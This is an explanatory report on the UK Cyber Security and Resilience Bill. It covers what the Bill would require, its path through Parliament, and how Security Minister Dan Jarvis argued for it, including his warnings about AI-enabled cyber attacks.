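# Dan Jarvis and the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

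## What is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and what was Dan Jarvis's part in it?

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill is proposed UK legislation on the cyber security of services the country depends on, such as electricity, hospitals, transport and drinking water. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. It would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), the UK's only cyber security rules that apply across sectors, and extend them to data centres and to managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT under contract. As of 6 December 2026, the Bill is not yet law because the two Houses of Parliament have each passed it but have not agreed on the same text. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December.

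Dan Jarvis, the Labour MP for Barnsley North, was Security Minister when the Bill began its passage. He holds that post again now, after less than six weeks as Defence Secretary in the summer of 2026. He argued for the Bill in speeches and in Parliament, and warned of attacks carried out with AI. However, the technology department sponsored the Bill, and other ministers took it through both Houses.

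### The rules the Bill would amend

The UK, then still an EU member, made the NIS Regulations in 2018 to put a 2016 EU directive into effect. Most of the organisations with duties under the Regulations are "operators of essential services" in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure (the exchanges and address systems that keep the internet running). The Regulations cover only operators above a certain size, such as water companies that supply 200,000 people or more. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except those run by small firms.

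All of these organisations have two main duties. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the networks and information systems behind their services, and they must tell their regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that seriously affects a service. The Regulations don't list products to buy or settings to use, so each organisation works out what is proportionate and a regulator judges whether it got this right. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes guidance that regulators use to make this judgement, but it has no enforcement role.

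Twelve regulators handle enforcement, most of them responsible for a single sector. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees digital infrastructure, and the Information Commissioner oversees online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. The regulators can inspect an organisation, order it to fix a failing and fine it up to £17 million. In the written statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI and online safety, defended splitting the work this way, arguing that different organisations are vulnerable in different ways. He also wanted the regulators to act more consistently than they had.

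Narayan's main complaint was that the Regulations had not kept up with how attackers get in. His leading example was Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the NHS. A ransomware attack in June 2024 disabled its systems and disrupted five NHS trusts. The disruption delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, and the attack cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million. The case is a strong example of a gap in the rules, because the NIS Regulations put duties on the trusts but none on a contractor like Synnovis, however much the trusts relied on it.

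Narayan's other examples, recent incidents at Heathrow Airport and the retailer M&S, match the Bill's scope less closely. Both involved managed service providers, but the NIS Regulations do not cover retail, so in the M&S case the Bill would cover the IT contractor but not M&S itself. Narayan's statement also said that cyber attacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of GDP, and that over 600,000 businesses were attacked in the previous year. Most of those businesses are outside the Regulations and would stay outside them under the Bill, and Narayan acknowledged that the regime does not cover every UK organisation. The figures are good evidence that cyber attacks are expensive, but they don't show how much of that expense the Bill would prevent.

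The reporting duty also has a gap, because it depends on disruption to a service. An intruder who gets into a power company's network and waits quietly may never trigger a report. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems, even if the service keeps running.

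The last reason is legal and probably the hardest to dispute. Ministers made the NIS Regulations in 2018 under powers that came with EU membership and have since gone. Feryal Clark, Narayan's predecessor in the technology department, pointed out in the *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) that the government could no longer make the amendments it needed without a new Act. The EU, meanwhile, had replaced its 2016 directive with a wider one, NIS2, in 2022. Even someone who thinks ministers exaggerate the threat has a reason to want legislation if they want the rules changed in some respect. The loss of those powers also helps explain why the Bill gives ministers so many powers to change the rules later through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament than a Bill does.

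The government has presented the Bill as a limited reform. "We regulate only where we must," a minister told Parliament in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, and called the existing Regulations a targeted intervention that had "fallen out of date". One of the disputes over the Bill was whether its scope is too narrow.

### The Bill's path through Parliament

The Bill spent more than five years in development, according to Martin (2026) in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The previous, Conservative government consulted on changes to the rules in 2022. Labour promised a Bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative programme, and Clark's policy statement followed on 1 April 2025. At that point the government had not decided whether this Bill would include some of the larger proposals, such as regulating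 data centres and letting ministers direct organisations on national security grounds. Both were in it by November.

In each House, a UK Bill has a formal first reading, a second reading debate on its principles, line-by-line examination in committee, a report stage at which members can amend it further, and a third reading. If the second House changes the text, the Bill passes back and forth until both Houses agree on every word. Royal Assent then makes it an Act.

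The table gives the dates for this Bill, with the office that Jarvis held at each.

| Date | Stage | Jarvis's office |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Introduction, Commons | Security Minister |
| 6 January 2026 | Second reading, Commons | Security Minister |
| February 2026 | Committee, Commons | Security Minister |
| 14 May 2026 | Carried over into the new session | Security Minister |
| 16 June 2026 | Report and third reading, Commons | Defence Secretary |
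| 17 June 2026 | First reading, Lords | Defence Secretary |
| 14 July 2026 | Second reading, Lords | Defence Secretary |
| From 1 September 2026 | Grand Committee, Lords | Security Minister |
| 26 October 2026 | Report, Lords | Security Minister |
| 2 November 2026 | Third reading, Lords | Security Minister |
| 24 November 2026 | Commons considers the Lords amendments | Security Minister |
| 7 December 2026 (due) | Lords considers the Commons amendments | Security Minister |

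The Bill's longest pause came in the Commons, where the committee finished on 24 February and MPs did not debate the Bill again until June. The committee had received about forty written submissions from companies such as Microsoft and National Grid and campaign groups such as the Open Rights Group. The parliamentary session ended during the pause, which normally makes a Bill lapse, but MPs can vote to carry a Bill over, and they had a motion to do so before them on the day of the second reading. The Bill could therefore resume in May at the report stage, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official record of its stages.

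A Lords Grand Committee meets outside the main chamber and does not hold votes, so peers who wanted to change the Bill against the government's wishes had to wait until report stage in the autumn. They defeated the government twice in October. The government had already tabled its own amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported.

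The two Houses still have to agree on the Bill's text. Business Quarter describes the business for 7 December as examination of Commons amendments, so MPs did not simply accept the Lords' version. If peers agree to the amendments, Royal Assent can follow quickly, but if they insist on their own version, the Bill goes back to the Commons again. No rule limits the number of rounds, though the Lords, as the unelected House, usually gives way.

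### Jarvis's offices

Jarvis served in the Parachute Regiment, with postings to Kosovo, Iraq, Sierra Leone, Afghanistan and Northern Ireland, and resigned his commission to stand in the by-election that brought him into Parliament in 2011. He later became the first mayor of South Yorkshire while remaining an MP. LabourList's *Who is Dan Jarvis, Labour's new Defence Secretary?* (2026) dates his work on security policy to 2023, when he became Labour's shadow security minister.

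After Labour won the general election, Jarvis became minister of state at the Home Office on 6 July 2024, a post usually called Security Minister. On 6 September 2025 he also became minister of state at the Cabinet Office, and he held both posts until 11 June 2026. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP*, gives these dates.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the rules for operators of essential services. The Bill was therefore not Jarvis's, although both his jobs included cyber security. At the Home Office he dealt with cyber crime, threats from other states and oversight of the National Crime Agency. His Cabinet Office duties, which the government lists under *Minister of State*, included cyber security, resilience, civil contingencies and the group that looks after the government's own security. If a ransomware gang attacked a hospital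 trust, the National Crime Agency, which Jarvis oversaw, would be responsible for finding the gang, while the technology department's NIS Regulations would cover what the trust should have done to protect its systems.

Jarvis therefore spoke for the Bill as the minister who dealt with the attackers, supporting a colleague's legislation. His role gave him authority on the threat, but he was not formally responsible for the Bill's wording or for answering MPs' amendments.

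Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, and her junior ministers had that responsibility. UK Parliament's page on the Bill listed Kendall as its sponsor. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government and data, opened the second reading debate in the Commons. Narayan closed the debate and then led for the government in committee. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who had led on cyber policy since September 2025, was the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords.

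Jarvis left the security brief five days before MPs debated the Bill at report stage and third reading on 16 June 2026. John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary on 11 June, accusing the government of failing to commit enough money to defence, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Jarvis the job within hours, as AFP's *Dan Jarvis named new UK defence minister* (2026) reported. Dame Angela Eagle succeeded Jarvis as Security Minister the next day.

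Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July and gave Defence to Wes Streeting. On 21 July Jarvis returned to his old post as Security Minister, again shared between the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, and Eagle became Environment Secretary. Jarvis's brief is a little narrower this time. His Home Office duties still include cyber security and crime, but his biography now lists only the coordination of national security policy under the Cabinet Office.

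### Who owns the Bill now

After becoming prime minister, Burnham also abolished the technology department, which had written the Bill, and divided its work among several others. Cyber policy went to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Lisa Nandy, according to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026). SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* gives the same account. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, mentions telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service among the enlarged department's responsibilities but does not name cyber policy. Lloyd's move to that department makes the press reports easy to believe.

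Burnham kept Lloyd, who of the ministers who had handled the Bill mattered most to its timetable, because it was then in the Lords. She kept her post at the business department and took another at Nandy's department, where Murray also moved. Kendall left the government. Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet. Line-by-line scrutiny in the Lords began at the start of September, as planned, although some had expected the upheaval to delay the Bill.

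The reorganisation moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Record noted that this put AI security and cyber security in different departments for the first time. Three months later, the government was proposing to add AI incidents to the Bill, which now belonged to a department that did not have the institute's AI experts.

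## What would the Bill require, and who would enforce it?

The Bill would bring roughly a thousand more organisations under the NIS Regulations and make every organisation under them report incidents sooner. It would raise the maximum fines for large companies and let ministers give orders on national security grounds. The government widened those powers in August 2026 so that ministers could also order organisations to stop using a particular supplier.

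### Who would come under the rules

The table shows the size at which each new group would come under the Regulations and who would regulate it, based on the Bill of November 2025.

| Group | Threshold | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service providers | At least 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Information Commission |
| Data centres | 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner | Ofcom, jointly with the Technology Secretary |
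| Large load controllers | Control over 300 megawatts of electrical load | Ofgem, the energy regulator, jointly with the energy department |
| Designated critical suppliers | None | The regulator of the organisation they supply |

The Information Commission succeeds the Information Commissioner. The Technology Secretary's department no longer exists, so another minister will have to take over its half of the data centre role.

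Managed service providers are the largest group, numbering 900 to 1,100 according to the government's April 2025 policy statement. The Bill as introduced defines a managed service as the ongoing management of another organisation's IT under contract, by a provider that connects to the customer's systems or otherwise gets access to them. The Bill covers these providers because an attacker who takes over a provider's administrator accounts may be able to reach all its customers. It applies to them whether or not they are based in the UK.

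The definition excludes in-house IT teams and firms that sell software but never access a customer's systems. It is less clear whether it covers help desks. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed excluding help desks with no administrative control over the customer's systems, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). He presumably thought the existing wording might cover them.

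Providers that public authorities manage or control are also exempt, unless more than half their income is commercial. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, the government's reason is that these providers must already follow its cyber security strategy. An IT company that several NHS trusts own and run would therefore probably be exempt, while a private company doing the same work would not.

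The policy statement estimated that the rules would cover 64 data centre operators, with 182 sites between them. The government had classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 because so many other services run on the computers inside them. The threshold depends on the maximum power available to those computers, so an operator can't get below it by leaving racks empty. The Bill exempts data centres run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services to the government that handle secret or top secret material.

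Load controllers are companies that send signals to car chargers, heat pumps and batteries to change how much electricity they draw or supply. Someone who hijacked those signals could switch thousands of devices at once and unbalance the grid. The 300-megawatt threshold equals about 43,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, so probably few companies meet it. A battery that can both draw and supply 5 kilowatts counts as 10 kilowatts toward the threshold.

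In August the government proposed limiting this group to companies that adjust demand to help balance the electricity system. The rules would then exclude a carmaker that could switch its customers' charging on and off but didn't help balance the system. This would spare some companies the burden of complying, but an attacker could do as much damage through the carmaker as through a balancing company of the same size.

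A regulator could designate a supplier of any size as critical if it sells directly to a regulated organisation and depends on IT systems to do so. The regulator must also conclude that an incident in those systems could disrupt the customer's service, and that the disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Synnovis, the pathology company whose systems failed in 2024, fits this description well. It provided blood tests, not IT management, so it would not count as a managed service provider, and the Bill would cover it only if the health regulator designated it. The number of critical suppliers depends on how freely regulators use the power.

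### Reporting an incident

The Bill defines an "incident" as an event that harms, or could harm, the operation or security of a network or information system. A regulated person (any organisation with duties under the amended Regulations) would have to report an incident that has, or is likely to have, a significant impact. To judge the impact, the organisation would consider how badly the incident disrupts the service, how many users it affects, how long it lasts, how wide an area it covers and whether it has compromised data.

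The reference to security means the Bill covers quiet intrusions that the current rules miss, as long as serious harm is likely. The data test originally covered only data about a service's users. A government amendment from August extends it to any data about the service, such as the engineering plans of a water treatment works.

The rule for data centres is broader because it also covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. An operator would therefore have to report some attacks that it had stopped. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposed deleting the words "could have had".

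Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the organisation would have to send its regulator a first notice identifying the organisation, the service and the incident. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it would have to send a full report on the incident's nature, consequences and potential impact, as far as it knows them. The NCSC would receive both. Only the 72-hour deadline applies at present.

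After sending the full report, data centres, managed service providers and digital services such as cloud companies would also have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them as soon as reasonably practicable. Business Quarter pointed out that a genuine warning can look like a fraudulent one, since both may tell people to change their passwords. It cited a survey for the email company Exclaimer, in which 46% of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. The survey is only loosely relevant, because most of these customers are organisations with a contract and a phone number for their provider.

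Baroness Harding, who was chief executive of TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, wanted much more reporting. Her amendments would have required providers to warn customers within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and regulated persons to report near misses and to send a final report on an incident's causes a month after the full report. The Bill as introduced requires no final report, so a regulator may have to ask for an incident's root cause.

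### What regulators could do

Regulators can already inspect organisations, and the Bill would widen their powers to demand information. This matters most for the new groups, because a regulator needs to know who a company's customers are before it can decide whether to designate that company. The Bill would also let regulators recover the cost of this work by charging the organisations they regulate.

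Regulators could share what they learn with each other, other public bodies and authorities abroad. Lord Alton and three other peers proposed a ban on sending information to countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, and the Secretary of State would decide which countries those were. In October the government instead proposed a fixed list of permitted countries, which Telecompaper gives as the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This list would exclude most of the world's countries, but it is easier to apply than a judgement about each country's courts.

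The maximum fine is now £1 million, £8.5 million or £17 million, depending on how serious the breach is. Clause 21 of the Bill would replace these three caps with two tiers. For serious breaches, such as failing to take proportionate security measures or to report an incident, the maximum would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For lesser breaches, such as failing to register with the regulator, it would be £10 million or 2%. Peers had tabled no amendments to these figures by 26 August, although Baroness Morgan and two others wanted regulators to be able to fine senior executives personally as well.

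### An invented example

Suppose a private managed service provider with 300 staff runs the networks of five hospital trusts in England, and ransomware hits it early on a Monday. Each trust is an operator of essential services, and the disruption at each is serious enough to trigger that trust's own duty to report.

| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | Ransomware begins to encrypt the provider's servers |
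| Monday 03:00 | A night engineer discovers it, and the provider's clock starts |
| Monday 07:00 | Doctors cannot open test results, and the trusts' clocks start |
| Tuesday 03:00 | The provider's first notice is due at the Information Commission, with a copy to the NCSC |
| Tuesday 07:00 | The trusts' first notices are due at the health department, with copies to the NCSC |
| Thursday 03:00 | The provider's full report is due, after which it must identify and tell the customers affected |
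| Thursday 07:00 | The trusts' full reports are due |

Six organisations would send two regulators twelve reports about one attack. The NCSC would receive all twelve and would probably be the first to see that they described the same attack.

The Bill would not require the provider to tell the hospitals until Thursday. The hospitals would have known since Monday, because their screens were blank. The duty to tell customers is more useful when a customer's systems still work but the attacker has copied its data. A three-day wait could do real harm in that situation, and Harding's 24-hour deadline would have shortened that wait.

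Being attacked is not itself a breach of the rules, but the Information Commission could fine the provider for letting its administrators log in with only a password if it decided that this fell short of proportionate security. The next table gives the maximum fines for that breach, for a lesser breach, and for disobeying a national security order from a minister, which carries a higher percentage of turnover.

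| Breach | Rule (whichever is greater) | Turnover of £30 million | Turnover of £2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | £17 million or 4% | £17 million | £80 million |
| Failure to register | £10 million or 2% | £10 million | £40 million |
| Disobeying a national security order | £17 million or 10% | £17 million | £200 million |

For the smaller company, 4% of turnover is only £1.2 million, so the maximum fine is the fixed sum of £17 million, more than half its annual turnover. A fine that size is very unlikely, because the regulator must set an amount that is appropriate and proportionate. The 4% figure exceeds £17 million only when turnover is above £425 million. Among organisations already under the Regulations, clause 21 therefore raises the maximum fine only for those above that threshold, though smaller ones could face larger fines than now for less serious breaches.

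### What ministers could do

The Bill would let the Secretary of State publish a statement of strategic priorities, which all the regulators would have to take into account. This is the government's main way to stop the twelve regulators from applying the same rules differently. Ministers could also issue a code of practice, and would have to report at least every five years on how the legislation was working.

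The Bill would also give ministers a bigger power: to change the rules through secondary legislation, without a new Act. They could add an activity, such as food retail, if they considered it essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, and could choose its regulator and set its duties. They could also update security requirements for organisations already under the rules.

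Clause 43 would let ministers give a legally binding direction to a regulated organisation when a threat to its systems put national security at risk. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it would take priority over the organisation's other duties under the regime. In the Commons committee, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister said yes. Spencer later told the committee that the minister's follow-up letter "states something slightly different" (Hansard, 2026). The letter described laying copies of directions before Parliament as the government's "default position", which leaves room for exceptions.

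### Orders to drop a supplier

On 24 August 2026 the government proposed 64 amendments to create vendor-related directions, which are orders to stop buying a named supplier's products, restrict their use or remove them. A minister could give one after concluding that the products created, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. Clause 43 as introduced depended on a threat to an organisation's systems, whereas the new power would also allow action over a product the organisation had not yet bought. Baroness Lloyd, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, said the government could now act "before a threat materialises".

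Ministers could also give these orders to anyone outside the NIS Regulations who carries out an activity essential to the economy or society, or who supplies goods or services that such an activity depends on. In its memorandum on the amendments, the government says that some of these organisations already follow other cyber security rules, which give ministers no power of direction. It says that applying all of the NIS Regulations to them just to obtain that power would burden them needlessly. The August amendments extended clause 43 to the same organisations.

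The new power to block risky technology suppliers is modelled on the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which the government used to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks. Martin (2026) compares the two in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. Under the telecoms law, ministers must publicly designate a vendor as a security risk before acting against it and must send it a copy of the order. The new power has neither requirement, and it covers energy, water, transport and health as well as digital services.

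Ministers could keep these orders largely secret. They could forbid the organisation that receives an order from disclosing it, and forbid anyone they consult from revealing the consultation. They would normally have to consult the vendor first but could skip this on national security grounds. A vendor could then lose customers without knowing why and would have little chance to challenge the evidence or go to court. Other organisations using the same product might not learn of the risk. Martin noted that critics had called similar secrecy over Apple's iCloud encryption unsustainable and unjustifiable.

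The amendments contain several safeguards. Ministers would have to publish a notice of each order that names the recipient and summarises the reasons. Martin pointed out that the telecoms law has no such duty. Ministers would also have to report each year on how many orders they had given and in which sectors. An order would have to give the recipient a reasonable time to comply, and ministers could impose secrecy only where they considered it necessary and proportionate.

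The notice could reveal little about an order. It does not have to name the vendor, so the public might learn that a water company had received an order but not whose equipment it had to remove. Ministers could also leave out anything they thought would harm national security or cause unreasonable commercial damage, and the wording seems broad enough to cover the recipient's name. The annual count is harder to avoid, but it would not help anyone judge whether a particular order was justified.

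Parliament would have more control over who can receive these orders, because both Houses would have to approve the regulations listing the organisations or types of organisation covered. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations first, but they would lapse after 28 days without approval. Long recesses do not count towards the 28 days, so regulations made at the start of the summer could last for months before a vote. Anything done under the regulations would remain valid even if they lapsed.

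The government plans to start with a voluntary scheme, in which organisations can ask it to look at a purchase that worries them. The amendments would also let ministers make referral compulsory later, with penalties, if both Houses approved. According to the memorandum, current intelligence does not justify a compulsory scheme.

### When the duties would apply

Most of these duties would come into force only when ministers made further regulations after Royal Assent. Much of the detail that organisations need to comply would also come through secondary legislation. Designated critical suppliers are the clearest example, because the Bill sets out how a regulator would choose them but leaves their security and reporting duties to later regulations. An organisation that expects to be designated cannot yet work out what compliance would cost.

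The government has said it will also wait to use the vendor power until regulations set time limits for its own decisions, so that a hospital or power company does not spend months waiting to learn whether it can sign a contract. Ministers have not yet decided whether the culture department or the Cabinet Office, where Jarvis now holds one of his two posts, would give the orders.

After the Bill becomes law, the main regulations will still need consultation and then time in Parliament. The new duties are therefore unlikely to apply before the second half of 2027, and many seem more likely to start in 2028.

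## How did Jarvis argue for the Bill, and how much of his case rested on AI?

Jarvis said little about the Bill and rarely connected it to AI. His main public statements on cyber security before he left the post in June 2026 were four speeches, an answer in the Commons and an open letter. Two of the speeches came before the Bill's introduction and did not mention it. He referred to it briefly in a third speech, in the Commons and in the letter, but he presented it as part of the response to AI only in the letter. He gave his strongest warning about AI in the fourth speech, to the CYBERUK conference in April 2026, but did not mention the Bill there.

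### Before Mythos

Jarvis gave the speech *Empowering the next generation of cyber experts* at Sheffield Hallam University on 18 September 2025, eight weeks before the Bill's introduction. He told the students that the threat from criminals and hostile states was growing, and cited attacks on Marks and Spencer and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The new measures he described were proposals to reduce ransom payments and increase incident reporting. He mentioned AI only as a study aid and as the technology behind a university project to detect phishing sites.

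About two weeks later, he addressed the security industry in the speech *International Security Expo 2025*. He said that the government must make sure "our laws are fit for purpose", and went on to discuss Martyn's Law, which requires some public venues to prepare for terrorist attacks. He included AI in his lists of technologies in which British firms were innovating. Neither this speech nor the earlier one mentioned the Bill, but that means little, since MPs did not yet have a Bill to debate.

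Jarvis mentioned the Bill, then three weeks old, in his *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* on 3 December. He said it would "play a vital role in keeping the country secure" but didn't explain how, and moved on to separate plans for ransomware legislation and for a legal defence to protect security researchers from prosecution.

In the same speech, Jarvis gave his first example of criminals using AI. Fraudsters had invited an employee of the engineering firm Arup to a video meeting in which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was an AI-generated fake. The employee sent them $25 million in 15 payments. Jarvis did not connect this story to the Bill, and the connection would have been weak. The NIS Regulations do not cover engineering firms, and the criminals deceived a person rather than breaking into a computer system.

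The next day the Conservative MP Andrew Rosindell asked Jarvis in the Commons about the cyber security of national infrastructure. Jarvis began with the Bill, which he said would "strengthen the resilience of UK critical national infrastructure", according to Hansard's *National Infrastructure* (2025). This was his clearest account of the Bill's purpose, and it fits the Bill's text well. Rosindell then raised the danger of blackouts and transport disruption, and Jarvis replied that his joint post in two departments helped the government to coordinate. Neither mentioned AI in the exchange.

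### The open letter

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Jarvis and Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, responded on 15 April with *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders. They warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. The AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested. It also estimated that the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, were doubling every four months, instead of every eight months as before.

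Kendall and Jarvis then listed what the government was doing. They mentioned the institute and the NCSC first, then gave the Bill half a sentence, saying it would strengthen protections for services "from the NHS to the energy system". They did not say which of the Bill's provisions would help against AI.

They advised businesses to use "the same cyber hygiene measures" against AI attacks as against any others. They wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. If so, general security duties like those in the Bill could help against AI-enabled attacks without mentioning AI.

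Ofcom cited the letter the following week when it wrote to tell the operators of essential services it regulates that continued investment in cyber defence was critical. It described the institute's finding more cautiously, saying Mythos was "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ofcom could send this warning without the Bill because the existing Regulations already require proportionate security, and a regulator can reasonably expect more of an operator as the threat grows.

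### The CYBERUK speech

Jarvis spoke at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, in Glasgow on 22 April, while the Bill was waiting for its report stage in the Commons. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, he said that Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws with no fix yet, across the major operating systems. Experts and automated tools had missed some critical flaws for more than twenty years. He argued that AI was helping less skilled attackers, automating attacks and finding weaknesses faster than any human team could patch them.

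His main proposal was to use AI for defence. He asked the frontier AI companies to work with the government on systems that would autonomously find and fix weaknesses in the country's most critical networks. He said commercial security products were valuable for the wider economy but would not be enough for critical national infrastructure. He called the project "a generational endeavour" and promised a formal agenda "in due course", but gave no budget or date.

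The Bill is also meant to protect critical infrastructure, so it is more surprising that Jarvis didn't mention it in this speech than in the first two. He may have left it out because he was asking for something it could not provide. A regulator can fine a water company for neglecting its software, but that doesn't produce an AI system to repair it.

The speech also included plans for ordinary businesses. Jarvis said that basic cyber security was "no longer optional", but the Cyber Resilience Pledge he offered was voluntary. A company that signed would make cyber security a board responsibility and join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them. It would also require its suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections.

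Jarvis also announced £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses and improve resilience in unspecified "priority areas". According to the press release *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* (2026), the money would go through existing schemes over three years, which works out at £30 million a year.

### What became of his promises

Kendall launched the pledge in July, after Jarvis had moved to Defence. *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that more than 60 organisations had signed, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone. By mid-September, more than 140 had signed, according to the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). Baroness Lloyd had written to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses before the launch, so the response was respectable, though small compared with the number of companies in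 the country.

The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, as SC Media noted in *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). Jarvis had told the FT summit that the year's four biggest cyber crime incidents were the attacks on M&S, Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover. Of those four companies, only M&S was among the first signatories.

In November 2026 the government began offering smaller firms a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials, which it announced in *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

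The National Cyber Action Plan has been delayed repeatedly. Jarvis promised it for spring 2026 in his Commons answer, and at CYBERUK he promised it for the summer. It was meant to improve on the 2022 strategy, which he said had been too long and unclear about what the government expected of business. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that the plan was close to publication in July when Starmer's resignation delayed it. Officials then planned to publish it in mid-November and now aim for 9 December. The *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), published in January, is a separate document about public sector security.

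The autumn budget allocated money to the AI defence project, with £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and £70 million for an NCSC centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that security companies and open-source developers will build Cyber Shield's agents on a platform from the NCSC. The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks, a more modest aim than the automatic repairs Jarvis described.

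David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. In its annual review, the NCSC still expects defenders to keep the advantage in the long run, provided they invest, because they control the systems under attack.

### The attacks he cited

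Other ministers based their case less on AI and more on recent attacks and their cost. Jarvis also cited attacks, but mostly on companies the Bill would not cover.

| Target | Did Jarvis cite the attack? | Would the Bill cover the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Synnovis | No | Only if a regulator designated it as a critical supplier |
| Marks and Spencer | Yes | No, but it would cover its IT contractor |
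| Co-op | Yes | No, unless ministers later added food retail |
| Harrods | Yes | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Yes | No |
| Heathrow Airport | Yes | The Regulations already do, and the Bill would add its IT provider |

AI is not known to have played a part in any of these attacks, and Jarvis did not claim that it had. M&S's chairman told MPs in July 2025 that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone. AI can make impersonation easier, but criminals have long impersonated people without it.

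The examples show how much damage an attack can cause. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) put the estimated cost to M&S at more than £300 million, and Jarvis told the FT summit that the Bank of England considered the Jaguar Land Rover attack a factor in the economy's contraction that September. But the examples are weaker evidence for this Bill, because it could help retailers and manufacturers only indirectly, through their IT providers. Synnovis, a hospital supplier that the existing rules don't cover, would have been a better example.

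### The figures

At CYBERUK, Jarvis said the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) gives the exact figures as 204 in the year to August 2025 and 89 in the previous year. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, "nationally significant" covers the top three categories on the NCSC's severity scale.

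The press release for the speech mentioned this increase and attackers' growing use of AI in the same sentence, but did not claim that AI caused it. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the increase came before Mythos and the rate then levelled off. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the NCSC was handling about four such incidents a week in April 2026, roughly the same rate as the previous October. Hostile governments were by then responsible for most of them.

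In June, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave a figure that supports the Bill better than the government's £14.7 billion cost estimate. He said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations supporting it in the year to May 2026. About 75% of them seemed to be linked to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), by the defence think tank RUSI. The organisations affected are much closer to those the Bill would regulate, whereas the government's estimate mostly concerns firms outside the Bill and dates from before Mythos.

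Security duties can help even against state-linked attackers. The NCSC's annual review found that they often got in through flaws that already had a fix the victim had not installed in time.

### How attackers used AI in 2026

Jarvis's warning in April was largely a forecast. Tests had shown what Mythos could do, but there was less evidence of criminals doing the same. Even in September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

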